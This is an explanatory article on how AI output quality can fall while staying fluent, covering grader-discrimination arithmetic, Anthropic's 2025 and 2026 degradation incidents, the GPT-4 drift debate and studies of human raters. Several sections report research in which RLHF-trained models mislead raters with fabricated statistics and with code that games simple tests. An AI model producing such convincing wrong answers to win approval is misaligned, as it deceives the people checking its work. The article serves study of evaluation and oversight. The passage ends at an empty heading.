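# Detecting a decline in the substance of AI outputs when their surface form stays the same

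## What does it mean for an AI output to get worse while looking the same?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write summaries, reports, computer code and mathematical arguments. The quality of that work can fall when a developer updates a model, when a company swaps it for a cheaper one, or when a single task runs on for a long time. Sometimes anyone can see the fall, because the text turns clumsy or breaks off. In other cases the answers stay as fluent, as long and as neatly laid out as before, and only a person who checks the content will find that it has become less reliable. Take two versions of a paragraph about an invented company:

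> Revenue rose 15% last year and costs rose 11%, so the profit margin widened. This strengthens the case for a second warehouse.

> Revenue rose 15% last year, while costs rose 19%. Because revenue grew faster than costs, the profit margin widened, which strengthens the case for a second warehouse.

If the accounts give 11%, the later version contains a wrong figure and a conclusion that no longer follows from it, though only one digit has changed. An attentive reader can spot the faulty inference from the paragraph alone, but needs the accounts to spot the wrong figure. Had the error been 14% instead of 19%, the conclusion would still have followed, and a reader without the accounts could not have detected the mistake.

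*Surface form* means everything a reader can judge without checking the content: fluency, tone, length, layout and apparent confidence. *Substance* means whether the content is correct, complete, supported and soundly reasoned. A *hidden decline* is a fall in substance with no matching change in surface form.

### The forms and settings of a hidden decline

False claims are the most familiar form of this decline. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) includes two answers to a technical question about machine learning, one from ChatGPT and one from a smaller model that the researchers had trained to copy it. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct while the smaller model's is wrong throughout.

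Omissions are harder to see, because a page with something missing can still read well. In one task from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models had to split a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them again. A model that lost an entry along the way would still produce a tidy ledger, but with one line fewer.

A model can also invent evidence or reason badly from true premises. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) includes examples of both. In one, a model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the person checking it cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Other arguments read coherently but contained a subtle causal fallacy.

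In code, the equivalent is a program that runs but does the wrong thing. The people who checked programs for Wen and colleagues wrote a few small tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. In one pair of faulty programs, the tangled one passed the checkers' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The other passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for a checker to find the error easily.

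The setting matters too, because it determines what an evaluator can compare the output with. If one system gets worse over time, the natural comparison is with its earlier output, if somebody kept it. Users who didn't keep any can only rely on their memory of how good the answers were.

When a cheaper system imitates a better one, an evaluator can compare their answers side by side but may still not see the difference. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs from Gudibande and colleagues' best imitation model as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations brought little or no improvement over the original model on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and it lowered some scores. Gudibande and colleagues explain that a model can pick up style from a little training data much more easily than it can pick up knowledge. Their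 models are long out of date, but this explanation doesn't obviously depend on the models' age.

Errors can also build up within one long task, where the output can be compared with the starting document. Laban and colleagues had 19 models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professional fields, choosing edits that a perfect model could reverse exactly. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost an average of about 5% of the content after two edits and 25% after twenty. Most of the damage came from occasional severe errors, so a user who checked only a few edits could easily have missed it. Early scores also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1 out of 100) but differed widely after twenty (48.3 and 64.1).

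### From accuracy to approval

A *human rater* is a person who judges outputs, and may be a crowd worker, an ordinary user or an expert. The rater may score one output or pick the better of two. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for instance, users type in a request, read two models' answers and vote for one.

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers often automate it. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score outputs or choose between them. A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human preferences to give outputs numerical scores. They can then train another model to produce outputs that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen and colleagues point out that a reward model inherits the weaknesses of the people whose preferences it was trained on. If those people tend to approve of confident wrong answers, RLHF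 will favor confident wrong answers.

The alternative is to check the output against a *reference*, meaning a trusted answer, source text or record. Answer keys and software tests work this way. A reference can have gaps, as the small tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment did, but good prose does not change the result of the check.

Any imperfect grader accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive what this does to a comparison between two systems. Let *x* be the system's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, its *false acceptance rate*. The grader's overall approval is then

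approval = *s* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *x*

If accuracy changes while *s* and *f* stay the same, the *f* standing by itself cancels when one approval figure is subtracted from the other. What remains is

**change in approval = (*s* − *f*) × change in accuracy**

The quantity *s* − *f* is the grader's *discrimination*, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the version of this relationship solved for *x* to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

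Now suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. The 65% is realistic, since Wen and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate in one of their experiments. The grader's discrimination is 0.25, so the approval score changes by only a quarter as much as accuracy does.

| | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 80% | 65% | 85% |
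| After, with the same grader | 70% | 65% | 82.5% |
| After, with more convincing errors | 70% | 80% | 87% |

In the middle row, the share of wrong answers has risen from one in five to nearly one in three, but approval has dropped by only two and a half points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

A grader with a high overall rate of correct verdicts can still miss this kind of decline. If a system is 80% accurate, a grader that accepts every output is right 80% of the time but has zero discrimination. Collot and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which two judges looked for rule violations among 1,000 responses. The first judged 90% of them correctly and the second 85%, but the second had the higher discrimination, 0.61 against 0.49.

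An evaluation also needs more items when its grader has low discrimination. A difference between two versions must be large enough to distinguish from chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If the grader reduces the measured difference to a quarter of its true size, chance variation must also shrink to a quarter, which takes 4² = 16 times as many items as a perfect grader would need. In general, the number of items grows roughly as one over discrimination squared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same scaling for LLM judges.

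The figure of 16 assumes that verdicts vary equally from item to item under both graders. Approval rates near 85% vary somewhat less than accuracy rates near 75%, so the exact ratio in this example is closer to 12. For an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point fall at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 290 answers from each version with a perfect grader and about 3,400 with this one. (Putting the same questions to both versions can reduce these numbers.)

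In the last row of the table, the false acceptance rate has risen along with the number of errors, so approval goes up by two points while accuracy goes down by ten. A larger sample would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong conclusion. With these numbers, a much smaller rise in false acceptance, from 65% to a little over 73%, is enough to hold approval at exactly 85% and hide the whole decline. Wen and colleagues measured rises of 18 to 24 points after training on human feedback or a stand-in for it.

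A grader can also treat two systems differently at the same moment. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen against those answers, but 12.7 points lower in the raw verdicts of an LLM judge, Mistral Large (the 95% confidence interval for the judged difference was entirely below zero). The reversal happened mainly because the judge accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since the judge saw only the reasoning, with the final choice removed, and bad reasoning can lead to a right answer.

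In principle, an evaluator who knows the grader's discrimination can recover the true change by dividing the measured change by it. When Fiedler did this using error rates from Qwen's answers alone, the estimated gap went from −12.7 points to −33.0. The correction works only if the evaluator knows how the grader behaves on each system, which requires trusted labels for both.

### Why fluent errors pass

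People accept wrong answers partly because of how they read. Psychologists use *fluency* to mean the ease with which a person takes in information, which covers more than smooth prose. Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in paler colors such as yellow. The students judged the easily legible statements true more often, although color had no bearing on whether they were true. The effect was around an eighth of a standard deviation, too small for legibility alone to explain a false acceptance rate of 65%.

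Larger features of a presentation can mislead in a similar way, as Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its explanation alone, and varied how long and how confident the explanation was. Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was confident or long, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, they put more confidence in the correct one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% when the output gave only the model's confidence level, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the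 subjects and the models were early ones, so the result applies best to readers who have no good way to check an answer, such as people asking about an unfamiliar field.

It can be reasonable to trust fluent statements. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Familiar statements are easier to process, and in such an environment they are more often true than not. Polished writing used to be a similar cue. It took time and some command of the subject, so a polished report was modest evidence that its author had taken care over the rest. A language model can produce polished writing with little effort, whether or not the content is any good. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done largely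 by AI agents, complains that scientific manuscripts now present weak results in prose as confident as that of a real contribution.

There is some evidence that complex prose, which used to go with better scientific work, now goes with worse work in papers that show signs of AI assistance. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints, using data up to June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among recent papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among papers that showed them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The study is correlational, depends on an imperfect detector of AI-written abstracts, and measures complexity by the length of words and sentences, which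 is not the same as ease of reading.

People can adjust to a change like that if they find out about it. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first saw statements that they knew to be true or false, and the easily legible ones were always false. When they moved on to unfamiliar statements, they judged the *less* legible ones true more often. They reversed their usual habit after seeing a series of cases in which they already knew the right answer, and a user who relies on a model for facts they cannot check does not see such cases.

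## How has such a decline gone unnoticed in deployed systems?

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, twice served degraded answers for weeks before it worked out why, in 2025 and again in 2026. This happened even though a company that runs a language model is better placed than its users to notice a decline, because it can test the model on questions with known answers whenever it likes. Anthropic's published accounts of the two incidents are unusually specific about which tests missed the problem, though outsiders can't check most of the details.

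### Three server faults in 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The earliest bug began on August 5. It sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in much more text at once. At first, the bug misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

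Misrouting such a small share of traffic barely changes average accuracy. If misrouted answers were wrong ten percentage points more often than the rest (Anthropic does not give the real figure), misrouting 0.8% of traffic would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points, and the average score from a grader with a discrimination of 0.25, like the one in the earlier example, would fall by 0.4 of a point.

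Misrouting could affect some users much more than average, because once the wrong kind of server had answered a request, the same kind was likely to handle the follow-ups. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing wrong, so users' reports contradicted each other.

On August 25 a configuration error introduced a different kind of fault. Models running on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A user who had asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Readers can see a stray Thai word without checking the content, and a simple automatic search can find one, so this was not a hidden decline. Anthropic has since added such a search to its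 release process. The corruption lasted eight days, while the misrouting went on for a month before engineers deployed the first fix. But the same investigation uncovered both faults, so the difference is weak evidence that companies catch visible faults sooner.

The remaining bug affected how the software chose each token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks at random among the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these, and a compiler flaw sometimes made it drop the most likely token. The output could still look normal, because the next most likely token is often reasonable too. The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 masked the flaw until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed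 the underlying cause.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the decline. Its evaluations were noisy, so a small drop looked like chance. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer misses any mistakes corrected along the way. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation instead of one cause. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

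Anthropic responded by building evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and by committing to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. The second step matters for a fault like the misrouting because a test that reaches the model by another route can't detect a routing error, however many questions it includes.

### Three product changes in 2026

The next decline came from the software around the models. Claude Code lets a model read files, run commands and edit programs. Anthropic made three changes to it in March and April 2026 that lowered the quality of its work. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, describes how each change got past the company's checks.

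On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. More of it generally gives better results but takes longer, and at high effort some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of quality at medium effort, but the company considered this acceptable in exchange for much faster replies on most tasks. Users disagreed, and the company had underestimated how much the loss would matter. It added notices telling users how to raise the setting, but most stayed on the default, and it reversed the change on April 7.

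The change of March 26 contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, which short tests never reach, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. User reports prompted the search, but engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, with the related code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found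 the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

On April 16 Anthropic added a word limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The limit was 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While later investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. The surface form did change in this case, but Anthropic had asked for shorter answers, so they gave nobody a reason to suspect that the code had become worse.

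Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing prompts line by line. It will wait before releasing any change that might reduce quality, then roll it out gradually. More of its staff will use the exact version customers have.

The independent developer Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were based on real problems, though not in the models themselves. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmarks run with an older one. A benchmark score describes a model together with its instructions and settings, so it can become inaccurate when the developer changes any of them.

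### Evidence from the session logs

In early April, before Anthropic gave its account, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a detailed complaint about Claude Code as issue 42796 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Ben Vanik did the complaint's data analysis, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post on the incident. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) used Claude Code's records of 6,852 working sessions, including 234,760 actions such as opening or editing a file. Claude itself wrote the report from this data.

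The main measure is the number of files the model read per edit. The last column below is an estimate calculated from the report's counts and percentages.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read | Approximate number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 1,200 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 14,400 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 14,900 |

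A log of the files a model opened can show whether it read the surrounding code before writing a new function. A reviewer who sees only the function can't tell, because it may look equally tidy either way. An edit to an unread file is not necessarily wrong, but it is more likely to clash with code elsewhere or repeat something that already exists. Vanik's report describes one such mistake, in which the model inserted new code between a comment and the function it described. Each line was fine by itself, but the comment now appeared to describe the wrong code. Counting reads requires no judgment about quality, so a user can do it automatically every day.

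The two accounts agree that Claude Code got worse in March, and both link the decline to the model's reasoning, but they differ on when it began. The weekly ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest change on Anthropic's list.

Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, offered a possible explanation in his reply to the complaint. On February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched the default to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides at each turn how long to reason. Cherny later read five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already set to high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said his team was investigating. Anthropic's published account does not list adaptive thinking as a cause,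 and *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the idea may not have survived further investigation. Vanik wrote in the same discussion that he got his results with adaptive thinking off and effort at the maximum and, if so, neither setting explains them.

The two sides also disagree about motive. Vanik's report linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to stop showing the model's reasoning, which took full effect by March 12, and Vanik accused the company of hiding a cut. Cherny replied that the change affected only what was displayed. The report also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. The report's most extreme hourly figure is based on 13 blocks of reasoning, logged at 1 a.m. Anthropic had also stated after the 2025 incident that it never lowers quality because of demand.

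The logs are decent evidence that the model's way of working changed, but much weaker evidence for the February date or for what caused the change. The "good" period contains about a twelfth as many edits as either later one, and Claude had deleted most of the January logs. The weekly ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 within that period, before Anthropic made any change that either side has named, so other factors evidently affect it. Vanik was also expanding his operation in early March, from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more across ten projects, and different work may need less reading. The claim that requests to the model rose eightyfold from February to March also looks doubtful. The report counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally triggers at least one request, so some February data is probably missing.

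### When a measured decline is something else

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and report a decline in substance when something else has changed. By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks, including 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

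The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which probably made the code display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and tested the programs again. The March version still passed 52%, but the June version now passed 70%, so the drop had disappeared. With 50 problems, those rates amount to 26 and 35 passes, so the improvement may be partly chance.

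The other headline result came from asking GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. In the first version of the study, every number was. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always gives the same answer scores either 0% or 100% on a test that contains only primes or only composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they tended to guess.

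The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and roughly 95% have a prime factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 could evidently identify many of these easy cases.

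GPT-4 did get worse at this test, but the change was visible in its output. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version provided and the June version omitted, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behavior rather than a loss of capability. Further training can alter how a model responds to a prompt without removing the underlying skill, and a different prompt may still elicit it. They add that this is little comfort to users whose usual prompts have stopped working.

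Formatting can create false improvements too. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between the two versions. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

The study's results on medical exam questions are closer to an ordinary decline in accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old errors while making more new ones. (Paired tests, covered in a later section, use these item-by-item changes.) James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

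### How much can complaints tell a developer?

Users made similar complaints of a decline in all three years. In 2023 OpenAI denied having degraded GPT-4, and some users took the denial as gaslighting. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. They mention a common alternative explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations the more they use it. Complaints would then grow steadily even if the model never changed.

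A rise in complaints can also be too small to notice. If users reported one in every 1,000 normal answers and one in every 100 degraded ones (hypothetical rates), reports would rise by only about 7% when 0.8% of answers were degraded, which could easily be mistaken for a busy week. They would more than double when 16% were degraded. Both shares of degraded answers come from the 2025 misrouting. Similarly, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the early August reports from normal variation, and then saw a spike on August 29.

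Complaints about quality also get mixed up with other grievances. While Claude Code was performing badly, Anthropic was testing changes to its subscription plans, and some users were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Annoyed customers may judge the answers more harshly, so the number of angry posts is poor evidence of whether quality has declined, or by how much.

A complaint is far more useful when it comes with the exchange that prompted it. Cherny could check the effort setting and the amount of reasoning at each turn because a user had sent identifiers for five sessions. Anthropic credits the discovery of the 2026 faults to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. These reports can also cover conditions that a company's tests leave out, such as a session resumed after an hour's break.

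All of this depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Programmers often do, because a faulty program may crash or fail a test, and Claude Code users could watch the model contradict itself as it worked. Someone who receives a tidy summary with one item missing has no such warning, so complaints about those summaries could stay flat no matter how common the omissions became.

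## Do human raters notice wrong content in well-written answers?

To check for a decline, a developer can pay people to judge a sample of answers from before and after a change. This is the usual method for open-ended writing that has no answer key. The ratings can fail to show a decline in substance because raters miss the errors, or because they notice them and still give the answer a good score. Most of the experiments on this used models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact figures are out of date, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that people miss many errors.

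### How much a factual error costs

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors, and some were correct but in the faulty English of a language learner. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

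On the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons between pairs of answers. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each verdict. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged 200 of the same pairs and spent about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

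| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers barely penalized factual errors. Their ratings imply that a worker would prefer a correct long answer to a long one with several major errors only 59% of the time, and would prefer the long answer with major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. The major errors were obvious, as in an answer that recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

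The experts did much better on major errors, choosing the correct answer about 83% of the time. But a single minor error, such as a wrong number or an invented name, lowered an answer's score from the experts by only 25 points. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, but this did not significantly improve the crowd's judgments.

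*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much different errors lower ratings, using errors already present in the texts rather than planted ones. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts, most of them written by four language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the scores from the marked errors. In this model, a formatting error lowered the score by about 0.76 points and irrelevant content by 0.60, while a factual error lowered it by only 0.35 and misrepresenting the material in the user's request by only 0.21.

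These weights cover only the errors that crowd workers had noticed and marked, so a factual error lowered the score less than half as much as a formatting error even when it was visible enough for someone to report. Carelessness doesn't explain this very well. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time.

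Even when people ask the questions themselves, moderate and minor errors seem to have little effect on which answer they prefer. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 5,200 votes by users of Chatbot Arena and estimated how often an answer would win if it were better than its rival in one respect and equal in 28 others. An answer with fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for fewer minor errors, which is no advantage. Users also clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits.

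In that study, GPT-4-Turbo identified the errors and graded their severity. Four of the researchers checked its error labels and agreed with 85% of them. Mislabeled errors would tend to pull the estimates toward 50%, so users may be somewhat more sensitive to errors than these figures suggest.

### Errors that raters do not report

Hosking and colleagues also tested how many factual errors crowd workers find, and whether an answer's tone affects that number. They instructed five models to answer in different styles, then asked crowd workers to check 1,500 of the answers for errors using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to get a better estimate of the true error rate.

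| Style of answer | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If a developer had switched from the cautious style to the authoritative one and relied on crowd raters to find errors, reported errors would have dropped by more than two thirds, while the researchers' count would have nearly doubled. This is the worst case from the approval formula, where false acceptance and the number of errors both rise.

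The researchers' figures are rough because they checked about 60 answers in each style. The three percentages probably represent about 6, 12 and 14 errors, so some of the difference between styles could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the gap between the crowd's figures and the researchers' is large in the lower two rows and is unlikely to be due to chance.

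Lack of time is a better explanation. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent a little under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, too little time to look up many facts.

Gudibande and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models to imitate ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The researchers had removed programming prompts because they didn't think crowd workers could review code reliably. As they trained their models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the workers' ratings soon leveled off, while accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, began to fall.

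That comes close to directly observing a hidden decline, but the crowd and the test used different questions, so the answers that the crowd read may not have required some of the lost knowledge.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues directly measured how often raters accepted wrong answers, using better raters than most studies do. For questions about long passages, they hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training phase. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with experience in the language. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

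The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. In the programming task, the rater had ten minutes and could run the program on any test they wrote. No rater knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

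For question answering, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

| Training reward | Change in approval | False acceptance rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
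|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three. Raters spent at least as long on the later outputs. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). In the first row, they ended up less accurate than random guessing.

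The approval formula shows where the extra approval came from. If accuracy *x* stays the same, then

change in approval = *x* × (change in *s*) + (1 − *x*) × (change in *f*)

where *s* is the share of correct outputs that raters accept and *f* is the false acceptance rate. A wrong verdict is either a correct output rejected or a wrong output accepted, so the share of wrong verdicts is *x*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *x*)*f*. Adding its change to the change in approval cancels *s*:

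change in approval + change in wrong verdicts = 2 × (1 − *x*) × (change in *f*)

For programming, the left side is 14.3 + 14.4 = 28.7 points and *f* rose by 18.3 points, which implies that about 78% of the programs were wrong. Wrong programs account for the entire rise in approval, since 78% of 18.3 points is 14.3 points. The acceptance rate for correct programs stayed at about 62%, and discrimination fell from 0.33 to 0.14.

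At these rates, approval could rise even if the programs became much worse. Before training, raters approved about 37% of the programs. After training, they accepted 48% of the wrong ones. If the trained model had got every program wrong and raters had still accepted 48% of them, its approval rate would have been higher than the original model's.

The same calculation for the first row of the table gives an accuracy of about 55%. Raters' acceptance of correct answers fell from about 56% to 47%, while their acceptance of wrong ones rose to 65%. Discrimination was therefore about −0.18, which means that a fall in accuracy would raise approval. All of these figures are estimates, because the calculation treats accuracy as exactly constant and Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

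The experiment has several limitations. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. The programming reward depended on passing two easy tests, so training did not encourage code that handled the hard cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, false acceptance rose much less.

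Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce a model that games its reward. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they say they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

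The original paper's list of training data gives the question-answering model's input as the question and the answer options, with no mention of the passage. This may mean the model never saw the passage. If so, it had to invent its evidence, and few people would deploy such a system without giving it the passage.

The critique badly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. Whatever produced the misleading answers, selected and reasonably well-paid people who were short of time accepted up to 70% of the wrong ones.

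### A decline that people did notice

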